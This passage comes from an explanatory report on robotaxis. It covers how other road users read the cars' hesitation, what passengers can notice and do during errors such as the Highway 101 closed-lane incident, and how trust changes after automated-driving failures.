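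They tried the measures on two recordings, one of a car suddenly cutting in and one of a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. Human drivers caused both events, and nobody asked the people involved how surprised they were. The researchers suggest using the measures to evaluate automated cars, but the paper does not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Such a comparison would also have to specify whose surprise to measure, because a San Francisco resident who has driven behind robotaxis for two years will expect some of the braking that startles a visitor.

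### Hesitation on video

The best-known field study of these misunderstandings is *The Halting Problem* by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had mostly filmed from inside self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the scenes. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. As the car approached and slowed, the two adults waved it on. The car stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, it moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolled down the window and apologised for the car.

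The car failed to interpret the family's wave, and the family could not tell what the car would do. An 11-second stop is strong evidence that a driver is giving way, so it was reasonable for the family to step out. On the legibility score, the car matches the third car in the table, except that it paused much longer before it went.

Brown has since filmed automated cars in the United States. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that he found them slow to decide at four-way stops, where drivers normally go in the order they arrived. Sometimes a self-driving car sets off at the same moment as another car and then stops again, leaving the other driver unsure whether it will go. This can also happen between two human drivers, but one of them usually resolves it by waving.

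His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that stopping is not always a safe response to uncertainty, because it can cause new problems. She says interaction between people has no "time-out mode". She thinks a vehicle should be able to move quickly when someone has made room for it. An oncoming driver who has waved a robotaxi through and watched it sit still may well give up and go, perhaps just as it starts.

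These studies show in detail how misunderstandings happen, but not how often, because people post drives in which something interesting happened and researchers choose clips where the interaction broke down. In the footage that The Conversation describes, the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to stop, even for a slightly misplaced traffic cone, but this doesn't show how often they stop across all encounters.

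Passengers in China describe similar behaviour. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis, and took 22 rides themselves in three cities. Several interviewees found the cars too cautious. One said that a car kept letting others go until it seemed certain that moving was safe, and remembered one standing still for more than 30 minutes. Another thought that people can sense whether a pedestrian wants to cross, whereas the car only detects that someone is there. In one case, two robotaxis met at a turn and each waited 10 or 20 minutes for the other, a situation two human drivers would probably have resolved in seconds.

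These accounts are young volunteers' memories of riding in the car, so they are indirect evidence of what other road users perceive. But their complaints about slow starts and misread pedestrians match Brown's footage of other companies' cars in another country, which makes it less likely that one company's software caused the problems.

### Start-up delays in open-source software

Robotaxi companies don't publish how long their cars wait before moving off, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They ran 50 cases with a simulated pedestrian on a crosswalk, three times each. In 140 of the 150 runs (93%), the car waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path. Their overall rating puts only 71% of runs in its two most cautious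 categories, apparently because it also accounts for how far to the side the pedestrian was. In six runs the car made the opposite mistake and entered the space less than a second after the pedestrian had cleared it.

When a vehicle ahead pulled away, Autoware followed conservatively in 87% of runs. In another test, it began a left turn on a green light, then slowed and stopped in the intersection for no reason that a driver behind would have seen. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light on the cross street would drive through, and Autoware yielded to that car.

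Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's sensors and gave the software the true positions of everything around it, but it still hesitated. The delays must therefore arise in prediction, planning or control, which suggests that better cameras alone won't make an automated car set off promptly.

The results are weak evidence of how long a Waymo car would wait, because Autoware passed only 6 of 14 basic driving tests, and Liu and colleagues estimated its crash rate at about 1,000 times that of human drivers. But the results show that the same system can be too cautious in ordinary situations and still crash often. A car's slow start is therefore not proof that it is safe to step in front of it.

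### Who goes first at a junction

Measurements of real traffic are a better guide than selected clips to how people generally respond to automated cars. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied junctions with a stop sign on every approach, using recordings from Waymo's cars and from a former test fleet of the ride-hailing company Lyft. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths meet and the next vehicle reaching it, and calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to avoid a collision. The table gives the averages for vehicles whose paths crossed.

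| Measure | Fleet | Human first, human second | Automated first, human second | Human first, automated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between vehicles (s) | Waymo | 4.08 | 3.83 | 5.33 |
| Time between vehicles (s) | Lyft | 4.68 | 3.85 | 7.35 |
| Braking needed by the second vehicle (m/s²) | Waymo | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Braking needed by the second vehicle (m/s²) | Lyft | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

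When the automated car went second, it left a longer gap than human drivers did, by about 31% for Waymo and 57% for Lyft. Human drivers who went second needed to brake harder behind an automated car than behind another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers hesitate because they can't tell whether the automated car is yielding. That is plausible, but they had only recordings of vehicle paths, without drivers' accounts, and people following automated cars more closely would produce the same figures. All the braking values are very mild. Even 0.88 metres per second squared is about a ninth of hard braking, so on average these were not near misses.

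Other drivers treated the two fleets differently. Rahmani and colleagues checked which vehicle would have reached the meeting point first if both had kept their current speeds. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often been due to arrive second, and had gained ground on the way. This happened less often with Waymo's cars, which also pulled away more like human drivers. The researchers conclude that drivers bullied the Lyft cars more, probably because those cars drove more conservatively. Another difference between the fleets could explain the result, since Lyft's recordings came from one Californian city and Waymo's from six.

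### Smaller gaps when cutting in

Drivers who change lanes also seem to leave automated cars less room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars to study moments when a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. There were 706 cases in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others. In a subset with similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed doesn't explain the difference.

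The distributions of gaps overlap a great deal. Drivers who cut in ahead of Waymo's automated cars left less than 10 metres more often than those who cut in ahead of human-driven vehicles (68.0% against 51.8%), but they left less than 5 metres less often (9.1% against 14.4%).

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have unconsciously learned that Waymo cars reliably slow down and adjusted their idea of a safe gap. The Waymo cars did slow more in the two seconds after a cut-in, by a median of 2.4 km/h against 1.4 km/h for human-driven vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues had no data on drivers' intentions, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that automated cars may keep a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, creating more space for this kind of lane change.

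The cars that cut in ahead of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it was. The paper describes this as a higher closing speed, but a faster car in front is pulling away, which makes a small gap less dangerous. The paper also gives a median minimum distance of 12.1 metres during the lane change, which should not be larger than the median gap at entry, 7.58 metres. Until this inconsistency is resolved, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size. The direction agrees with earlier research that the paper reviews, including a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car.

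### Lights, words and a tail

If a car's movement is ambiguous, an obvious remedy is to give it another way to signal what it will do. Engineers have tried lights, text on the bodywork, projections on the road, mechanical arms and artificial eyes. Li, Gui and colleagues (2025) review this work in *TailCue* and report promising results for how well pedestrians understand such cars, but they also list limitations. Young children can't read text, other people may not know the language, and bright sunlight can wash out a screen. Artificial eyes are hard to see from a distance. Even a pedestrian who understands the message may not trust it enough to cross.

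The best recent comparison of different signals used a robot dog, not a car. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed each of 210 people ten short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the signal:

- **No signal:** about 14%
- **Body movement, such as leaning into a turn:** about 44%
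- **Lights:** about 58%
- **Speech:** about 82%
- **Text:** about 88%

People chose from six answers, and without a signal they did no better than chance. They did far better with text than with the other signals, but the text told them the answer, with phrases such as "turning left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and participants had nothing else to watch. A driver approaching a junction at 30 mph has less time to read and more to look at. The advantage of text over movement would therefore probably shrink on a real road, though not necessarily disappear.

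The experiment also tested conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot leaned left. People were no less confident than when the robot gave no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. If a car's display and its movement disagree, road users may likewise not become cautious, and some will act on the wrong signal.

Li and colleagues attached a robotic tail to an automated car and a delivery robot to convey emotions through its movements, but the 21 people who watched videos of it did not recognise the emotions consistently. Even if they had, few drivers would know from a car's emotion what it was about to do. More conventional designs can also be hard to interpret. Indicators work because vehicles everywhere use them in the same way, whereas people would have to learn what a pattern of coloured lights means if only one company uses it.

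A display also can't be more reliable than the plan behind it. Avedikian's robotaxi had a signal that everyone understands, and the signal was wrong. A screen telling pedestrians to cross would create the same risk if the software then changed its plan, and a cyclist on the far side might think the message was for them. It seems safer for a display to show what the car is already doing, such as waiting for a pedestrian, than to invite someone to act.

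### Easier to learn, easier to exploit

Some people argue that automated cars are easier to read than human drivers because they behave more consistently. Several of Deng and He's interviewees liked that robotaxis don't get distracted, get angry or compete with other drivers. Other road users benefit from this too. Human drivers vary with mood, skill and hurry, and a stranger has only a few seconds to judge an approaching driver. What someone learns from one robotaxi applies to thousands of others that run the same software.

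The junction data give some support for this. The time human drivers left when merging varied much less behind a Waymo car than behind other human drivers, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds against 1.88. Rahmani and colleagues think automated cars may make the traffic around them more uniform, though they want evidence from more places.

The smaller gaps in front of Waymo's cars and the pushing-in at junctions may result from the same consistency, since drivers can only take advantage of a car's caution if they can count on it. Some drivers apparently read automated cars rather well, at least in predicting that the cars will let them go first. When drivers push in, passengers get a slower, jerkier ride. One of Deng and He's interviewees blamed frequent hard braking in Wuhan on drivers who changed lanes or overtook in front of the robotaxi.

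It is less clear whether this also makes the roads more dangerous. The crash records don't show that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often per mile. But a driver who assumes that every automated car will give way could be wrong, because the car may fail to detect them, or may run another company's software or a newer version than the one they learned from. Waymo has already reprogrammed its cars to drive more assertively, and nothing on the outside of a car shows that its behavior has changed.

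Consistency also helps less when people can't see what causes a car's behaviour. They can easily learn that robotaxis start slowly at four-way stops, but they can hardly anticipate when one will brake because it wrongly predicts that another car will turn.

Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour slightly so that drivers can't systematically exploit them. This might discourage some lane changes on a freeway, but it would make the cars harder to read for pedestrians at the kerb, who gain nothing from the change. It seems better for the cars to move off promptly once the way is clear and slow early when it isn't. Drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars less often than Lyft's, and Waymo's cars pulled away more like human drivers than Lyft's did.

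## What can a passenger notice, and what can they do?

A robotaxi passenger has no driver to judge, and the car's movements are hard to interpret, so the best warnings usually come from the road ahead, such as cones, standing water or a row of police cars. A passenger who spots them early can often end the trip or change its destination. Once the car starts to make an error, the passenger can do much less, because most errors unfold faster than the riders' controls take effect.

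### Reading a driver and reading a car

A passenger can notice many of the things that make a human driver dangerous. The driver may yawn, glance at a phone, shout at someone who has cut in, or drive at 50 in a 30 zone. These signs are useful warnings because one cause can lead to many errors. A sleepy driver may drift out of lane, miss a red light or brake late, and will probably still be sleepy ten minutes later. The passenger can therefore know it is time to get out without guessing which mistake will come next.

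The passenger can also speak up, although people often don't. One of Deng and He's interviewees, who called himself introverted, found it awkward even to ask drivers about the music or the air conditioning. Telling a stranger to slow down is presumably harder, and a robotaxi rider can avoid that conversation by pressing the pull-over button. Human drivers also make errors without visible warning. A passenger in the Ford Taurus that turned across the Honda's path in NHTSA's survey would probably have noticed nothing wrong until the turn began.

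The braking, steering and hesitation that a rider feels in a robotaxi are weak evidence of danger because they are common on safe rides. Waymo tells riders in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* that they may notice more sudden braking than they are used to. As an invented example, suppose that a serious error happens on 1 ride in 10,000, and that the car brakes hard on 90% of those rides but also on 20% of ordinary ones. After a hard brake, the chance that the ride includes a serious error is 0.00009 ÷ (0.00009 + 0.2), or about 1 in 2,200. Now suppose that riders see cones or workers in the car's own lane on half of the rides with a serious error, but on only 1 ordinary ride in 5,000. After a rider sees them, the chance is 0.00005 ÷ (0.00005 + 0.0002), or 1 in 5, so they are far better evidence than the braking, even though the braking feels more alarming.

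Some errors give passengers no sign beforehand. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) mentions a passenger whose Waymo swerved into oncoming traffic without warning in December 2025. The other driver swerved too, and the cars missed each other.

Riders also have to be awake to notice anything. So many doze off that emergency crews in Austin call them "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. A taxi driver can shout at a sleeping passenger or shake them. Still, a tired person is much safer asleep in a robotaxi than driving home.

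### What the screen can show

Robotaxis usually have a passenger screen that shows the road, the vehicles and people the software has detected, and the car's planned path. In Waymo's cars, the screen also shows the arrival time and gives instructions if something interrupts the trip, according to *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the passenger safety plan Waymo filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

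The picture on the car's screen is most useful for noticing errors of perception. If a passenger can see a cyclist through the window but not on the screen, the software may have missed the cyclist, though the designers may also leave some objects out to keep the picture simple.

The car's screen is much less useful for noticing errors that come after detection. It could have shown the Phoenix utility pole in the right place, which would have reassured a passenger, even though the software had given the pole a low damage score. It could also have shown the towed pickup correctly, because the software only mispredicted how the pickup would move.

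The planned path is a better clue, because a passenger can see that a line running between cones into a closed lane is wrong. But the software keeps replanning, so the line may change only moments before the car changes course.

Written explanations might help passengers, but they can also calm them at the wrong moment. Deng and He cite an experiment in which detailed text kept passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. That is welcome when the car has braked for a good reason, but passengers should feel less safe when the car is making a mistake.

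### Do people see trouble coming?

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) reports that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise a risky situation before something went wrong. The wording is misleading because these people were online workers with driving licences who were watching video clips, not driving.

Xiang and colleagues collected 277 clips that drivers posted online, each showing one "micro accident", such as weaving in the lane, a wrong lane change, emergency braking or running a red light. They picked 40 at random and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event, about the time a driver needs to perceive a risk. Each participant watched one clip and answered as if supervising the car. Participants predicted an event in only 61 of the 189 responses to the shortened clips (32%).

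Many clips also showed the car's central screen. Viewers rated an emergency as more likely when the screen showed misread lane lines (4.78 on a seven-point scale) than when it showed no error (3.94). A misidentified object barely changed the rating (4.03). With only 40 clips in all, these averages probably rest on a few clips of each kind, but they suggest that people can overlook a misidentified object even when the screen shows it.

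The main result applies only loosely to robotaxi passengers. Xiang and colleagues describe the cars as Level 3, but the drivers had to watch the road, so the systems were driver assistance. Drivers may also prefer to post clips in which the car is at fault. Because the sample contained no uneventful drives, we can't tell whether the 32% had spotted something or simply tend to expect trouble. Viewers couldn't feel the car move, as passengers can, but the researchers had told viewers to look for risk, while most passengers are looking at their phones.

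Passengers would probably do no better than the viewers did, but the 0.4 seconds matter less to them because a robotaxi passenger can't brake, as a supervising driver who sees a hazard that late still can. It matters more to passengers whether the danger is visible at least half a minute ahead, which the study did not test.

### A closed lane on Highway 101

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in the Waymo that entered a closed freeway lane on the night of May 18, 2026. They were going home from San Mateo to San Francisco's Mission District, and were about five minutes into the drive along Highway 101 when they reached road works, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

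Slade gave the fullest account in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*. The first sign of trouble came at a merge, where one lane had disappeared, other cars were pushing in, and the Waymo seemed unable to find a place among them. Slade filmed this on his phone. The couple expected the car to pull over, but it drove through the cones and accelerated along the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds, reaching about 70 mph by Slade's estimate. They could see construction signs, flashing lights, what they took to be trucks, and police in the distance. A highway patrol car chased them, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the closed lane, took an exit and pulled over in a residential street.

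They heard from Waymo only after that. Slade recalled the agent telling them that, from what she could see, it had seemed stressful. The agent asked whether they wanted to continue. They did not, and Slade took an Uber home.

Slade said that while the car was speeding, "No one was picking up." The passengers couldn't get into the driver's seat, and he said they couldn't open the door. In a post that SFist (2026) quotes, he wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless".

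Waymo's recall report confirms that its cars drove between the cones that night, but the speed and the closeness of the trucks come only from Slade's account. He also doesn't make clear whether the couple pressed the pull-over button. Pressing it might not have helped, because the software that would have looked for a safe place to stop had just treated a closed lane as a good place to drive.

Waymo's staff might not have answered in time even at their normal speed. According to the company's plan, they typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, three times as long as the car spent speeding up. At 65 mph, a car covers more than a mile in 60 seconds. The couple's best chance to act was probably during the failed merge, when they could see that something was wrong but the car had not yet passed the cones. Riders can't end up in the same position while Waymo's freeway rides are suspended,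 but the company has not said how long the suspension will last (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

### Stopped on the tracks

On the morning of January 7, 2026, a Waymo car with a passenger drove onto the light-rail tracks near Central and Southern avenues in south Phoenix and stopped. IBTimes UK describes a resident's video in which the passenger got out while trains approached from both directions. A few seconds later the empty car reversed along the tracks, and onlookers were unsure what it was doing. The car had left before police arrived.

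The tracks were fairly new, and there was construction around the road. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, suggested that this had confused the car, but he was guessing as an outsider. Later that month Waymo filed its passenger safety plan, which states that its maps include rail lines and that it designs its cars to avoid stopping on tracks, even in slow, heavy traffic.

The danger here was much easier to recognize than on Highway 101. Anyone can see rails and trains, and because the car had stopped, the passenger could get away. The passenger was right to leave, even though Waymo asks riders to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened when a ride stops unexpectedly. Waymo makes an exception after a collision if there is an urgent need to get out, and an approaching train is surely as urgent.

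Because the car reversed suddenly, a passenger who had paused behind it could have escaped the trains but been hit by the Waymo. Shutting the door also helps. InsideEVs reports that a Waymo won't move unless all its doors are fully closed, so an open door could have left this one on the tracks.

### What the controls do

A rider can end a trip with the pull-over option, which is in the app and, according to Waymo's *In-car features*, under the cabin preferences on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe spot, and the rider can cancel the request. The rider can also change the destination in the app. Neither control is an emergency stop, and Waymo's instructions don't list one. Omitting one makes sense because a rider startled by harmless braking could otherwise halt the car in a fast lane, where another vehicle might hit it from behind. But it also means that a rider who is right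 about a danger has no quick way to stop the car.

Passengers can talk to a support agent, but the agent usually can't drive the car. Torque News reports that Mike Johns called support from a Waymo that kept circling a car park. The agent said she couldn't make the car pull over and sent him to the app, which didn't work at first. It took a few minutes to get the car under control. Waymo's plan describes a separate Event Response team that can move a car remotely, but only in very limited circumstances, at very low speed and over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

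Riders may be able to get out even when they think they are locked in. In April 2025, a group in Austin believed that their stopped Waymo had locked them in beside moving traffic. Waymo told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that one of the riders had pressed the pull-over button, that the car had stopped on a road with a sidewalk, and that the riders could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice. The first pull unlocks the door and the second opens it. But the car's messages, though possibly both correct, gave no clear instruction. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a video in which the screen told the riders to "please exit now" while a voice kept announcing approaching vehicles.

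Opening a door while the car is moving is dangerous. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, two riders took off their seat belts and opened a rear door during a ride. The car detected this and slowed in its lane, but one rider had already stepped out. A rear wheel stopped on that person's foot and stayed there until emergency services lifted the car, according to the company report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Grabbing the steering wheel doesn't give the rider control. Waymo forbids it, and InsideEVs' *Resisting The Urge* explains that the car should respond by stopping safely and alerting support.

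In an emergency, Waymo riders can call 911 by phone or through the company's app. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo as saying that a call through the app also sends an urgent notification to its support staff. This makes the app the better choice if both are available.

An automated car may keep driving after a crash even when it is working as designed. Waymo warns in *What to do after a collision* that the car may continue to a safe place to stop. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was trying to do this. It was empty, but a passenger who had seen her fall would have known something the software did not, and would have had about seven seconds to act on it.

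Other operators' controls differ. MOIA, a German ride-sharing company, has a red SOS/Stop button above the seat in its test vehicles. According to MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, the button connects riders with control-centre staff, and a safety driver is still on board to help. In China, Deng and He found that riders were unsure what to do in an emergency. From their own rides, they judged that operators gave riders too little instruction. On one of those rides, the car kept reminding a researcher to buckle up but set off before the belt was fastened.

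A seat belt is the simplest protection, and it works even if the passenger has no warning of a crash. It matters more in a car that may brake suddenly or be hit from behind by another driver, which no passenger can foresee.

### Conditions to look out for

Failures around road works, floods and school buses have led to recalls, but the evidence on emergency scenes comes mostly from videos. In December 2025, a Waymo drove past a Los Angeles police stop at about 3:40 a.m. while a suspect lay on the ground and officers shouted at the car to move away. Hip-Hop Wired's *Driverless Waymo Vehicle Cruises Through Tense Police Situation In L.A*, which draws on NBC News, reports that there was a passenger inside. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that in November 2026 a Waymo tried to overtake a police rolling roadblock, and officers had to block it with their own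 vehicles. It was unclear whether anyone was inside.

A third case shows how a video can mislead. On November 20, 2026, an empty Waymo went through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. According to Waymo, as reported in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, an officer strung the tape near the stopped car, the tape fell to the ground, and the car then inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop.

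Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including some at crime scenes and road closures. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated, but a count alone can't show whether that is true.

Waymo has no separate instructions for most of the seven conditions in the table, so the fourth column applies its general instructions. The advice about timing is an inference from how the controls work.

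| Condition | Documented failure | Sign a rider may see | What a rider can do | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | Cars drove past closure signs, or between cones into closed freeway lanes | Signs, cones, flashing lights, a merge that the car can't complete | Request a pull-over before the cones begin; after that, stay belted and call support | 24 reported entries in 2026 |
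| Floodwater | A car slowed for water on a fast road, then drove in | Water across the road, heavy rain, slowing without stopping | Request a pull-over well before the water; call 911 if the car is in danger | Few published cases, but Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas |
| Emergency scenes | Cars entered a police stop and tried to pass a police traffic break | Flashing lights, tape, officers waving | Stay belted, call support and pass on what the officers want | Few cases |
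| Power cuts | Cars stopped in intersections and called for remote help | Dark traffic lights, a long wait | Stay belted and call support; anyone who leaves should check for traffic and shut the door | One outage, many cars |
| Large crowds | About a dozen cars got stuck after fireworks, some with flat batteries | Closed streets, people in the road | Choose a drop-off point outside the crowd; sound the horn from the screen or app if the car offers it | One evening |
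| School buses | Cars drove past stopped buses | Red lights and a stop arm while the car moves off | Very little in time; report it to support afterwards | Repeated: 20 cases counted in Austin and 6 in Atlanta |
| Stopping in traffic | Cars stopped beside or among moving vehicles and stayed there | Vehicles passing close by, horns | Stay belted and call support; if leaving is urgent, check for traffic and pull the handle twice on the side away from it | Few riders' accounts |

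For several of these failures, passengers can do the most before the ride. If they learn of heavy rain, a power cut or a fireworks display, they can take a train or a human-driven taxi instead. With school buses, the sign is obvious, but the car can pass the bus within a few seconds of moving off, before any request could take effect.

### Passengers who cannot see the road

Most of these signs are visual, so blind and low-vision passengers need other ways to tell what is happening. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied what such passengers want from a driverless ride. The 16 participants, seven of them totally blind, rode in small groups through an Australian city for about 50 minutes. To imitate an automated car, the human driver didn't speak to them.

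Visually impaired passengers followed the trip by its turns and sounds, and recognised familiar routes from the way the vehicle moved. Smooth driving and the click of the indicators reassured them. Some felt they would lose less than a sighted person would if there were no driver, and one said that if he couldn't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless".

However, they would lose someone to ask about what was happening. One participant wanted to be able to ask "what just happened?" after sudden braking, and another remembered how much it had helped when a companion explained that someone had pulled out in front of them. Most preferred spoken information to vibrations or other touch signals, and wanted it on request. Constant commentary made some anxious, and one found it almost mocking to hear about a bicycle that he couldn't see.

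Participants also worried about getting out. One feared being trapped by locked doors after an accident, and another pointed out that a car might not detect a pole blocking its door. The study can't show how they would respond to a real robotaxi error, because a person was driving and nothing went seriously wrong.

Waymo has features that meet some of these needs. Its Assistive Audio setting gives more spoken information, such as why the car is yielding. Support agents can look through the car's cameras to help riders find their way, and riders with speech or hearing disabilities can reach them by chat. Riders can also find the car by making it chime or honk, though Waymo limits the honking to avoid disturbing bystanders. A participant in Ma and colleagues' study said two honks were not enough for him to locate a car and that he would need a constant sound.

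Spoken explanations have the same weakness as the screen, because they come from the software that may be making the mistake. On Highway 101, a blind passenger would have felt the car accelerate and perhaps heard the police, but could not have known that the lane was closed. On the Phoenix tracks, they would have felt an ordinary stop. Following Waymo's general instruction to stay belted in would have been dangerous there, unless the passenger heard the trains or an agent looking through the cameras warned them in time.

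## How do errors change passengers' trust, and does that trust match the risk?

When people in an experiment feel an automated car swerve out of its lane, their trust in it falls by about a third, and a few minutes of normal driving can fully restore it. Trust is probably a poor guide to the risk of riding in a robotaxi. Serious errors are so rare that even a regular rider will almost certainly never experience one, while people who have never ridden may know the cars mainly from news of their failures.

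### Matching trust to the system and the situation

Most research in this area builds on a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is acting on that attitude, and people can have one without the other. For example, low cost was one of the main reasons Deng and He's interviewees first tried a robotaxi, and someone who trusts the cars completely may never ride in one because the service doesn't go to the airport.

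Poorly calibrated trust can be too high or too low. *Overtrust* exceeds an automated system's abilities and can lead people to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's abilities and can lead people to reject a useful system, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

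A passenger's trust can match the risk on average and still be wrong for a particular ride. Suppose a robotaxi makes a serious error on 1 ride in 100,000 in dry weather and on 1 in 1,000 during a flood warning. A passenger whose trust falls from 6 out of 7 on a dry day to 5.8 during the warning has barely responded to a hundredfold increase in risk. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also want trust to be specific, meaning it differs between a system's functions and changes with conditions. A rider might reasonably trust a robotaxi to stop for pedestrians but not to recognise a closed freeway lane, and should reconsider both judgements when the company changes the software.

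Robotaxi passengers benefit most from adjusting their trust to the weather and the route when they are deciding whether to book, because they have few choices once the car sets off.

Lee and See write that people can base trust on how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. They report that trust based on only one of these can be volatile. Most robotaxi riders probably rely on performance, since they can't inspect the software and rarely read about its operating conditions. Some of Deng and He's interviewees considered more than performance, and either doubted that the designers had enough real driving experience or were reassured by government oversight.

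### What 200 uneventful rides can teach

Suppose a rider takes 200 trips of 5 miles each without an injury crash. If crashes happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of covering a distance without one is e^(−rate × distance). In its own comparison with human drivers, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for the human benchmark. The table shows how well different experiences would distinguish a car with Waymo's rate from one that is only as safe as a human driver.

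| Experience | Chance at Waymo's rate | Chance at the human rate | How strongly it favours one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles, no injury crash | 99.93% | 99.62% | 1.003 to 1 for Waymo's |
| 1,000 miles, at least one injury crash | 0.067% | 0.376% | 5.6 to 1 for the human rate |
| 1 million miles, no injury crash | 51% | 2.3% | 22 to 1 for Waymo's |

If a rider initially thought the two rates were equally likely, 200 uneventful trips would raise their estimate of the chance that the lower rate is correct from 50% to 50.08%. At two trips a day, a rider would need about 274 years to collect the evidence in the last row.

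One injury crash should lower a rider's opinion of the car as much as roughly 111,000 uneventful trips would raise it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a similar imbalance in an experiment where people rated their trust in an automated pump after each of 60 trials. Their trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after failures on trials 26 and 40. Psychologists call this a negativity bias, but when failures are much rarer than successes, each failure is also much stronger evidence than each success.

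Riders can learn about common events from experience. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason every 50 miles would do so about 20 times in 1,000 miles. Riders' trust is therefore likely to depend on how comfortable the ride is, although neither hard braking nor a smooth ride is good evidence about rare errors.

### Trust after a driving error

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while free to watch YouTube on a tablet. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each 15-minute drive. On one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% if the swerves came early in the drive and 35% if they came late, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the group with early swerves, trust was rising again 10 seconds after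 the second swerve ended and recovered fully during the drive. These participants also watched the road more after the first swerve, but soon went back to the tablet.

Ebinger and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, because trust and attention followed what the car was doing at the time. The full recovery of trust is harder to justify, because several kilometres of normal driving don't show that the fault has gone, and nobody had told the participants why the car swerved. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found a similar rebound among people who watched 20 videos in sequence. Their trust dropped when the car failed and rose again at the next faultless video, even after two failures in a row.

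Participants in the simulator also trusted the car less on a drive with heavy rain and poor visibility (3.77 on average) than on a sunny drive (5.72). In the rain, they took over more often (3.3 times against 1.3) and spent less time looking at the videos (27% against 42%). But the car also swerved slightly on the rainy drive, and everyone did the sunny drive first, so the ratings can't separate the effects of the weather, the swerving and the order of the drives.

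Trust can also end up lower than it began. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* examined an external display that shows pedestrians what an automated car will do. Average trust in the display was 4.75 at first, rose to 5.32 after it worked reliably, and fell to 4.04 after it malfunctioned. The last rating followed a mix of correct and faulty signals, so the study doesn't show how far trust would have recovered after a longer run of correct ones.

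### What people feel when the car gets stuck

Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people two videos of real rides. In one, the car made no errors. In the other, it could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from remote staff, and did not clearly explain what was happening. Trust averaged about 5.2 out of 7 after the error-free ride and 3.4 after the other.

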